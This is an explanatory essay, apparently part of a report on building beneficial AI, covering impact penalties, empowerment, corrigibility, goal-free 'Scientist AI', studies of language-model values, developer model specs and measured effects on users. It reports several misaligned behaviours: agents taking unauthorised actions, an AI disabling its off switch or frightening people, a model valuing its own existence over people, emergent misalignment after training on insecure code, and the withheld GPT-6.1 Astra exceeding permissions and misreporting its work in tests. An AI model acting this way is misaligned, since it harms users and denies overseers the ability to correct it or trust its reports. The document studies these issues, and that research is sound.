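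The off-switch result depends on penalising gains as well as losses. An AI can pursue almost any goal better if it stays on, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from avoiding shutdown. But a penalty on gains can also get in the way of desirable change, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge.

### Safe without being beneficial

An AI that does nothing has no impact and receives no penalty. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the AI could achieve nothing more. The formula therefore subtracted the full λ for finishing, which left a reward of 1 − λ. Finishing was worthwhile when λ was 0.67, since the reward was 0.33, but the AI never reached the goal when λ was above 1.

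A penalty on impact also applies equally to good and bad changes. Eradicating malaria would change birth rates, wages and probably some election results, so an AI with a strong enough penalty would leave the disease alone.

Designers could gradually lower μ until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe, because nobody knows how large each reduction should be. A million reductions might have no effect, and the next might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. A useful range may not even exist, because if people can see that the AI has done anything at all, the news could affect economic policy and the future of AI research, which is already a large impact.

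One proposal is to penalize the AI for affecting the world but exempt the benefit that people want. The simplest way is to leave the content of the AI's message out of the penalty. The AI can then write anything but must not affect the world in any other way. The message itself could still be dangerous.

A more careful version works for stock tips. Suppose there are 1,000 stocks, and the designers will announce in a year whether the recommended one did best. If the AI never came on, a random device would choose the stock and be right one time in 1,000. The AI has to make the world in which its tip succeeds resemble the world in which a random tip happened to succeed. It can raise the chance of a good tip, but only by giving one that the random device could also have produced.

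Armstrong and Levinstein also describe two AIs, Alice and Bob, that help aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice works out one coordinate and Bob the other. Alice's penalty counts only her impact in worlds where Bob is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so giving the right coordinate has almost no impact by her measure. The same is true for Bob. When both are on, the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if either AI can observe that the other is on, because it would then have to act on an assumption it knew was false.

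These cases require only a small value judgement. The designers need to know that they want the asteroid deflected, but they don't have to list the ways a powerful AI could ruin the world. Armstrong and Levinstein are right that people can usually describe the benefit they want much more clearly than all the harms they fear. But the method gives people only benefits they have thought of. Many low-impact AIs might also have a large impact together, a problem Armstrong and Levinstein think they can patch but not rule out in general.

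Designers also have to make judgements when they set the gridworld penalties. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing. An AI driver that compares its actions with doing nothing would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but choosing that baseline requires knowing what a car is for. They also suggest giving more weight to the states people care about and learning the weights from human feedback. This would let designers treat a person differently from a vase, but only by putting some human values back into the system.

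Nobody can list every state of a real office's email, so tests of today's AI agents define side effects as actions the user did not authorise. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 AI models on 201 tasks each, involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person or changing more than the user had asked. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was still 12.8%. The rate was 38.8% for tasks with ambiguous instructions, against an average of 8.4% for tasks with other kinds of trap. This suggests that many side effects come from the agent not knowing what the user meant, which a penalty on impact alone would not fix.

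AI models are also poor at recognising such mistakes as side effects. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), AI judges reviewed recordings of long computer tasks that contained 232 bad side effects. The best judge, GPT-5.5, correctly labelled 24.1% of them, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. It may have noticed some of the other side effects but given them a different label.

### Giving people more options

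The gridworld penalties measure what the AI can do, which may differ from what people can do. If a robot locks a woman in a room and keeps the key, the robot can still reach every state it could reach before, but a measure of the woman's options would fall.

Empowerment is such a measure. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about their future state:

E = max I(A; S′)

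A is the person's action and S′ is the state that follows. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, meaning how much someone would learn about one from knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions.

The woman in the locked room will still be there in an hour whatever she does. Her action carries no information about where she will be, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If an AI unlocks the doors so that she can go to any of four rooms, her choice determines which room she ends up in. It takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one of four possibilities, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the AI instead carries her to whichever of the four rooms it prefers, she may see all of them, but her empowerment is still 0 bits because her actions don't affect where she goes.

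*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes empowerment as a general guide for robots, with aims similar to those of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws. A robot would protect itself, protect its human partner and respond to what the partner does. Salge and Polani demonstrated this in simple scenarios. The robot would not need to understand human language or conventions. It would have a reason to keep its partner alive, because a dead person's actions have no effect. Empowerment would also discourage it from keeping the partner locked indoors for safety.

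*AvE* (2020), whose name stands for "assistance via empowerment", turned the idea into a reward for an assistant:

R = R_original + c × E_human

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is an estimate of the person's empowerment, and c sets the weight of E_human. The main attraction of the approach is that the assistant does not have to work out what the person is trying to achieve. This matters because an AI that learns preferences from behaviour can misread a smoker who wants to quit.

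### Assistance without knowing the goal

Empowerment is hard to compute in complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced a method that trains neural networks to estimate it from experience. The method uses "effective empowerment", which can differ a lot from empowerment because it depends on how the person actually behaves, not on the best they could do. If the woman with four open rooms always goes to the kitchen, an observer learns nothing new from her actions, and her effective empowerment is 0 bits. If she goes to the kitchen half the time and the bedroom half the time, it is 1 bit.

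The paper proves a link between effective empowerment and what people want:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (average reward)

The average reward measures how well the person does at their own goals, β measures how reliably they choose better options, and e is about 2.72. An assistant that raises effective empowerment therefore raises the minimum average reward the person can expect.

This holds only if the assistant looks far enough ahead, every state of the world is reachable, and the person's goals are spread evenly over all possible states. The last assumption is doubtful because it makes a future in which the woman is ill as likely to be her goal as one in which she is well. People want only a small, unevenly distributed set of the possible futures, so an assistant might make goals easier to reach on average while making the ones people actually have harder to reach.

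The experiments used *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook together. The partner was a program trained to imitate people, and no real person took part. The table gives the average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Inferring the partner's rewards | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
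| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped kitchen, the assistant that tried to infer its partner's rewards did much worse than one that moved at random. Acting on a bad guess about what someone wants can therefore be worse than not guessing at all. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the new assistant waited until its partner put an onion in an empty pot, then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. It followed its partner's lead without any description of the partner's goal.

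These are good results for a system with no account of human good, but the paper also gives a case where such an assistant would harm people. A couple who have a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, so an assistant that maximised their empowerment might try to stop them from having one. The same could be true of marriage, or of anything else that people value partly because it commits them.

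Empowerment also counts options regardless of whether they are worth having. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot could replace the sushi on the belt with a vase and leave empowerment unchanged. A choice of four comfortable rooms and a choice of four freezing ones both give 2 bits. London and Heidari avoid this problem in their model of real opportunities by judging options against a person's considered values and a minimum level of basic capabilities, but somebody has to supply those values and that minimum.

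Somebody also has to decide how far ahead to look. A student who enters medical school has less choice over the next few years but more afterwards, so whether it empowers her depends on the time horizon.

### When helping one person takes options from another

An assistant that gives one person more options may leave someone else with fewer. For example, if a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, the rest of the team will find it harder to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated 25-square worlds that each contain a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes out of the user's way. The bystander counts as disempowered if their effective empowerment is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

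Some assistants were trained to raise the user's empowerment, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost across 100 layouts at each level of ability.

| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
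| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives produced the most different results when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

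The assistants caused some of these losses by not acting. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user. This counts as a loss because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander, though the bystander was no worse off than with an assistant that did nothing.

Yang and colleagues also proved a general condition for such losses. An action is a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. If the trained assistant chooses trade-offs often enough that the bystander's losses from them exceed any gains from its other actions, the bystander loses overall. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it explains why the same layout can be harmless with one objective and harmful with another.

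An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts in which the ordinary assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The bystander gained in 52% of them and was not significantly affected in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, though they say there is no "ground truth as to who to prioritize". Designers therefore still have to choose how to aggregate different people's options, as they would with welfare.

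Both studies of assistance used simulated people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants and raised the concern that systems trained to satisfy users in the short term may undermine their long-term empowerment.

### Accepting correction

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its overseers. An AI that is uncertain about people's preferences may defer to them, but only until it becomes confident, whereas corrigibility is supposed to last whatever the AI believes. If it does, the designers can start with a poor objective and improve it later. The car-factory AI, with its fixed preference for green paint, would not allow this.

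In 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues wrote that a corrigible AI would have to tolerate being switched off and not deceive or manipulate its overseers. It would also have to keep the off switch working and make sure that any AI it built was corrigible too.

This behaviour is surprisingly hard to get from a utility function. Suppose the wheat planner gets 10 points for completing the harvest and none if somebody switches it off. It then has a reason to disable the switch. If its designers offer 12 points for being switched off, it has a reason to frighten people into switching it off. If they offer exactly 10, the planner has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch. Soares and colleagues examined designs like the last one and concluded that none yet met all the requirements.

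In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Koen Holtman described an agent that does not resist when authorised people change its goals. It behaved as intended in simulations of several toy universes, and he proved that a closely related agent would do so in a much broader range of them. To keep the proof manageable, he had the second agent break ties between equally good actions by choosing one that leaves its own reward function untouched.

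Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. An AI that also wants something else, such as a good harvest, will sometimes have a reason to resist correction, but an AI that cared only about being correctable would not. Harms also hopes that a nearly corrigible AI would help its overseers find and repair its remaining flaws, since doing so is part of being correctable. This is plausible for flaws the overseers would recognise, but less reassuring if the AI misunderstands what correction means.

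Aran Nayebi formalized corrigibility in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). He calls it an "amoral" target because it does not require specifying everything people value. He divides the AI's objective into deference, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, and ranks the task last. His other work suggests that alignment becomes impractically hard when there are too many objectives, which is a reason to prefer a small set.

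Nayebi proves that this agent is corrigible in one round of a version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees everything. For an agent that acts over a long period and can create other agents, he proves a limit on the probability of breaking a safety requirement, even if the AI has learned each part of its objective with some error. The limit depends on the size of those errors. Nayebi says the remaining difficulty is to learn accurate proxies for the parts, so designers still have to measure what they care about. One of his requirements is that people benefit on the whole, which requires a standard of benefit that the proof doesn't supply.

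As with intent alignment, good results depend on who is in charge. Suppose nine in ten possible overseers would use a powerful AI to do 10 units of good, and the tenth would use it to do 200 units of harm. The expected effect is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.

Choosing overseers more carefully changes this, but making the AI more corrigible does not. If only one in a hundred overseers were harmful, the effect would be +7.9. With a corrigible AI, part of the problem of building a friendly machine therefore becomes a problem of government, which is to decide who may give the AI orders and who can remove those overseers. People have some experience with that problem, though not with overseers this powerful.

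Corrigibility does help when well-meaning overseers make mistakes, because the AI does not interfere when they revise an incomplete objective. But people have to notice that something is going wrong, and they may rely on the AI to tell them.

### Prediction without goals

A more radical approach is to build an AI that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that AI agents tend to develop a drive to preserve themselves, which can bring powerful agents into conflict with people. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning opportunities to act on the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but no goals or affordances.

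The system would have two parts. One would propose theories that explain the data, and the other would use the theories to answer questions. Both would work with probabilities instead of settling on a single theory:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose someone asks an AI whether draining the marsh will cause a flood in the nearby town within ten years. Under one theory, which has a 70% probability, the chance of a flood is 2%. Under the other, which has a 30% probability, it is 40%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or 13.4%. An AI that relied only on the more probable theory would answer 2%, and the town might then drain the marsh.

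A system like this could help scientists, including those who work on AI safety. Bengio and colleagues outline ways to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging unexpectedly, because they do not assume that the system would stay free of goals on its own. Their proposal is a research plan, so it doesn't show that anyone can build such a system or that it would be as capable as an agent.

Later work has developed the idea of using a predictor as a safeguard. For example, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a guardrail that blocks a prediction if it would raise the probability of harm too much. The predictor does not need to want to protect people, but somebody has to specify which harms count and how much extra risk is too much, and a definition of friendliness was supposed to supply those judgements.

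People also choose what to ask and what to do with the answers. If nobody asks about floods, even an honest answer about which marsh to drain for the most wheat may not mention them. A forecast of where grain will be scarce next year is equally useful to a relief agency and to a speculator who plans to buy up the supply.

Someone could turn the predictor into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to increase the wheat harvest, carry out that action, and repeat. The predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would behave much like the wheat planner, with a goal and the means to act that people had added. Keeping the predictor harmless therefore requires controlling who can connect it to other systems and which systems they can connect it to.

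Finally, some predictions affect whether they come true. Suppose people will hoard grain and cause a shortage if the predictor forecasts one, but will not if it forecasts a normal year. Either forecast would be accurate, so a predictor that aims only at accuracy has no basis for choosing between them. Choosing the forecast because it leaves people with enough to eat means choosing it for its effect on them.

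## Do present AI systems have human values?

Most of these designs are for AI that lacks human values, and it is not obvious that today's AI lacks them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learn a lot about human values from their training text. Developers then train them to behave well, and their answers often sound considerate.

Researchers have found that language models can describe what people value, that they express values in conversation, and that many of their choices are consistent enough to count as preferences. Each of these findings could be true without the others. For example, a historian can describe the Vikings' values without sharing them, and a man who cares only about stamps can have consistent preferences.

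### Describing and expressing values

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which value mattered more in every pair from a list of 16, including truthfulness, privacy and care. Adding definitions of the values hardly changed either model's ranking (the correlations were 0.976 and 0.991, where 1 means the same order), so the models apparently understood the words already. But a system can understand a value without holding it. The car-factory AI understood that its managers wanted red cars and still resisted a change to its goal.

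In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues studied the values that Claude expresses in ordinary use. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from eight days in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgement than on facts. A Claude model then labelled the values in each answer. If a user complained that his job didn't suit him and Claude suggested ways to reshape it, the label might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 different values, and human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels they checked.

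The most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Any competent assistant would show these, even one that was indifferent to people, so they are weak evidence that Claude cares about anyone. Huang and colleagues count something as a value if it appears to influence an answer, and they make no claim about what the model is like inside.

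The values Claude expressed also depended on the user. When people mentioned authenticity, Claude's answers tended to express it too, which might be agreement or just imitation. But imitation doesn't explain everything, because Claude often responded to an interest in deception with honesty. In 3.0% of the conversations, it strongly resisted what the user wanted. These cases are more informative, since an assistant whose only goal was to please users would have complied. But most of them involved requests that probably broke Anthropic's rules, so the resistance could also result from training to refuse such requests.

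### Consistent choices

Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models for this consistency, using 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer.

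Mazeika and colleagues then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the gap between the utilities into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If no set of numbers predicts the answers well, the model has no coherent preferences among those outcomes.

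The larger models' answers fitted such functions well. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, meaning the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would be circular a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers about three outcomes are circular.

This is good evidence of coherence, but a ranking can be coherent without being humane. For example, a program that always preferred the outcome with the longer description would almost never contradict itself. Mazeika and colleagues also found preferences that developers probably did not want, including cases in which a model valued its own existence above human well-being. They call these results evidence that value systems have emerged in AI.

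### Do the preferences do anything?

By Kennaway's standard, a goal must help select what the system does, so a ranking that appears only when someone asks for it is not a goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' rankings affect how well the models work.

The researchers first repeated the earlier procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were policies, or numbers of lives saved among particular religions, nationalities and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, which replicated the earlier finding about coherence.

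The researchers then had each model write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of three AI judges chose the better piece without knowing which outcome the prompt had promised. If the rankings reflected the models' motivations, the writing should have been better when a highly ranked outcome was at stake.

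| Version tested | Compared with | Wins for the version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. The models were able to do better, since a simple plea improved their work and the judges noticed the improvement. Highly ranked outcomes didn't produce better work than no outcome at all. This counts against the objection that a model had reason to try hard either way because funding to save lives is a good cause even if it ranks low.

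The last row of the table is harder to explain if models are indifferent to results. When winning would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse, even after Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the effect may be a milder form of refusal, but it does mean that the prospect of harm can change what a model does.

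Preferences can also matter in ways other than through effort. Zhou and Ackerman mention another study in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. An AI that recommended where to send aid could harm people by undervaluing some nationalities, regardless of how much effort it put into writing essays.

### What models choose in a dilemma

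Chiu and colleagues also compared what models say they value with what they choose in particular situations. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand 1,040 simple questions about risky behaviour by AI into detailed dilemmas, and used 3,000 of these. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has been exaggerating the benefits of an experimental medicine. Reporting this would be truthful, but terminally ill children would lose the medicine. If a model chooses to report it, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. From many such choices, the researchers calculated a rating for each value in the same way as a chess player's rating.

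The models' priorities, as inferred from their choices, bore almost no relation to the priorities they stated. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th out of 16 values when asked directly, but it came first in their choices. The correlations between stated and chosen priorities were −0.115 and −0.318. With only 16 values, chance alone could easily produce correlations of this size, so the negative values don't show that the models' stated priorities were the reverse of their chosen ones.

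The choices also varied less across settings such as healthcare and education than the statements did across wordings of the question. Choices are therefore the better guide to a model's values, but choosing in a written dilemma is still only answering a question. A model that chooses to report the exaggerated results in the dilemma might not report them if it were running the hospital's computers.

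Of the more than 20 models tested, the leading ones all ranked privacy first or second but disagreed about care. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11th. In one dilemma, an AI is grading a student's essay and notices a coded cry for help about the student's home. Gemini and DeepSeek alerted the people in charge, and GPT-4.1 and Claude did not. A thoughtful teacher might do either, because both privacy and care are human values. The models could therefore all have human values and still disagree, so having such values would not determine what an AI does.

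Attractive values don't guarantee safe behaviour either. Chiu and colleagues calculated how much more often models chose a risky action, such as deception, when a given value supported it. They found that even care could be associated with some kinds of risky behaviour. In the medicine dilemma, for example, an AI might lie about the results out of concern for the children.

### Choices that change with the wording

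A model's preferences are poor evidence of values if they change whenever a question is reworded. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found that rewording a problem could reverse the choices of many models, including Claude, Llama and Qwen, while DeepSeek's models were more consistent.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) helps to explain how a model can be coherent and unstable at once. A language model gives every possible next word a score. If it must answer with the single letter A or B, and the scores are a and b, the probability that it answers A is

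P(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Economists use the same formula to describe people's choices, with utilities in place of the scores. But a model has such scores for any question, so their existence doesn't show that it has preferences. The test is whether an option keeps its score when its place in the list or the other options change. The paper found that models were coherent about the economic content of their choices but also sensitive to these irrelevant features.

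Suppose two options have scores of 2 and 1, and being listed first adds 1 to an option's score. The model picks the better option 88% of the time if it is listed first, but only 50% of the time if it is listed second. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, which would give 69% here. This is a reasonable way to find the underlying preference, but someone using the model to choose between two medical treatments will probably ask only once, so the order of the options can affect the answer they get.

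People are also sensitive to wording, and nobody concludes that they have no values. A patient who cares about staying alive may accept an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate but decline it when told it has a 10% death rate. So these results don't refute the claim that models have preferences. They are more of a problem for anyone who wants to rely on those preferences, because incidental phrasing could change what the AI does.

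### Values that training can change

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The resulting model also gave some alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave people. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security. The model apparently generalized from the betrayal of the user rather than from the flawed code itself.

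Training the model to write bad code changed more than its code, which suggests that many kinds of good behaviour depend on something more general than a collection of separate habits. That makes it more plausible that models have something like values, but also that a small amount of training can spoil them. Training can also improve them. Mazeika and colleagues reduced a model's political bias by training it towards the preferences of a citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations.

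The evidence suggests that language models have preferences, but the evidence that they have human values is weaker. Some of the preferences researchers have measured have little to do with human good, and the ranking found in the writing experiment did not affect the models' work. The models clearly know human values in detail, and this knowledge sometimes influences what they do, but nobody has shown that it would still do so under pressure or after further training.

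### What developers ask for

AI developers disagree about whether an AI should itself try to benefit humanity. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models are instead meant to follow a chain of command that puts OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of developers who build products with the model, then the user's.

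Under OpenAI's approach, someone who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without having to justify the business. An AI that aimed to benefit humanity might well refuse. OpenAI argues that if models followed only the instructions they assessed as good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone who used them.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new text's five headings are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the first of these the foundation.

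In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had left the chain of command essentially unchanged, added a section asking the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and removed an instruction to love humanity. The company described such cuts as removing style guidance, but Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

The new version also takes a position on extrapolated volition. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider what a user might want on reflection, and can point out that he may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of his eventual decision as a decision he has already made. A model that privately worked out what people "really" want, or what future society should choose, would be replacing their judgement with its own.

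The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes a model with good character. It relies more on explaining reasons and trusting the model's judgement than on rules, though it includes a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and to put this above its other ethical values for now, because training might have given it bad values without anyone noticing. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but it should not lie or sabotage anything to avoid correction.

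OpenAI's approach is closer to intent alignment and Anthropic's is closer to the definition of friendly AI by values, but each company borrows from the other's approach. OpenAI's hard rules are moral judgements, and the OpenAI *Model Spec* (2025) already ruled out using its models to facilitate acts such as crimes against humanity. Anthropic hopes to instil values in its models, but does not trust those values enough to let them override human control. Both companies want their models to accept correction, and the difference between their approaches matters most for requests that are permitted but do some harm, like the tobacco plan.

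Under OpenAI's approach, the benefits of AI depend heavily on what users want. If a million people each ask for help with something slightly harmful, the model should usually help all of them, and nothing in the chain of command accounts for the combined effect. Anthropic's approach gives the model more reason to consider that effect. But one company's idea of good character could then influence a great many decisions, and a flaw in it would appear everywhere at once.

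Neither document is evidence of what the models are like. OpenAI acknowledges that current models do not fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In March, OpenAI gave several reasons for such gaps, including that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons nobody intended and then behave differently in a new situation. Yudkowsky made the same point earlier about labelled photographs of smiles.

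### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI rejected its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in the company's tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October for use in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively in these tests than its predecessor had. It sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

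Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made the model less prone than earlier ones to "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult, but that the company faced a choice between persistence and avoiding unauthorised actions. Persistence and unauthorised action are easy to confuse in training, because a model that keeps looking for ways round obstacles will finish more tasks, and some of those obstacles are rules.

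The results definition gave OpenAI nothing to judge, because the public had never used the model. OpenAI judged its dispositions instead, assuming that a model that oversteps its authority and misreports its work in tests will probably do so in use. The tests measured whether the model stayed within its authority and reported its work truthfully, which people need it to do so they can find and correct its other faults. They did not measure whether it would benefit humanity or whether it shared human values.

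These properties are only proxies, because an AI could have both and still do harm on instruction. But they are useful for rejecting a model. If it misreports its actions during a test, its makers have good reason to distrust it, whereas good behaviour might be imitated. The judgement also depended on a baseline, since the reports compare the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mint notes that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks, so a new model could match it and still be unsafe.

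Withholding the model also deprives people of whatever good it would have done, and nobody will find out how much that was. The loss is probably small if a corrected version follows soon. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. Betley's experiment is a reason to repeat all the tests after that training, not just the ones the model failed, because training that corrects one kind of behaviour may change others.

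## What effects of AI on people have been measured?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests, but such tests don't show how a model affects its users. Some researchers have tried to get closer to measuring those effects by scoring models' advice or looking for signs of harm in real conversations. Others have run trials that give people different chatbots and compare how the people are doing afterwards.

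### Scoring a model's advice

Most tests of AI models measure failures. HarmBench, which Laukkonen and colleagues mention, covers 510 harmful behaviours. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) instead introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores how well a model's answers support a good life.

Six of its seven dimensions come from a framework developed at Harvard: happiness, health, meaning, character, close relationships and financial stability. The builders added faith and spirituality, citing surveys in which people with an active religious life tended to flourish more. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Harvard programme, considers religious community a route to flourishing but not one of its main components. The builders work mainly at Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other religious groups, and Valkyrie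 Intelligence, an AI firm, with contributors from Biblica, a Bible publisher.

About 69% of the benchmark's 1,229 questions have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing exams in subjects such as nutrition and philosophy. The rest ask for advice, such as how to tell whether you are isolating yourself too much. Language models playing the part of experts grade the advice with a list of yes-or-no questions, including whether the user could act on it. One answer can count towards several dimensions. For example, if advice about retirement savings suggests talking to family, the judge for relationships may grade it too.

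The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores, which is the seventh root of their product.

| Model | Dimension scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 70 on all seven | 70 | 70 |
| Uneven | 80 on six, 10 on one | 70 | 59 |

A model that scored 0 on any dimension would score 0 overall. Inequality between people lowers Nash welfare in the same way.

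Of the 28 models tested, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100, and the small Llama 3.2 1B scored lowest, with 44. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current systems. None reached the builders' target of 90, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The models averaged 81 on finance but 35 on faith, so adding faith as a dimension lowered the totals. o3 scored 43 on faith, and the geometric mean of its other six scores is 78, compared with 72 overall.

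Some of the scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini got 85 for its advice on character but answered only 6% of the exam questions on character correctly. Guessing among four options would get about 25%, so the question format probably caused the low exam score. GPT-4o mini was also one of the judges, and it comes from the same company as the top-scoring model. Hilliard and colleagues say research is mixed on whether models give higher scores to models from their own family.

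Even with perfect judges, the benchmark would measure a model's answers, not their effect on people's lives. Someone may ignore good advice, and advice that suits most people may be wrong for the person who asked. Hilliard and colleagues accept that finding out whether people flourish because of a model's advice would require following them over time.

### Signs of harm in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It defines an interaction as disempowering if it leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Unlike the empowerment formula, this definition doesn't count a person's options.

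Suppose a woman who loves a forest is deciding whether to support a plan to clear it. An AI could tell her the land is only scrub, pressure her into thinking jobs matter more than trees, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view. In each case she might have as many options as before.

The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, usually could not see what users did after a conversation, so they used an automated tool to rate each conversation's potential for disempowerment. The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At a rate of one in two thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 such cases a day. The problems were concentrated in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships and health.

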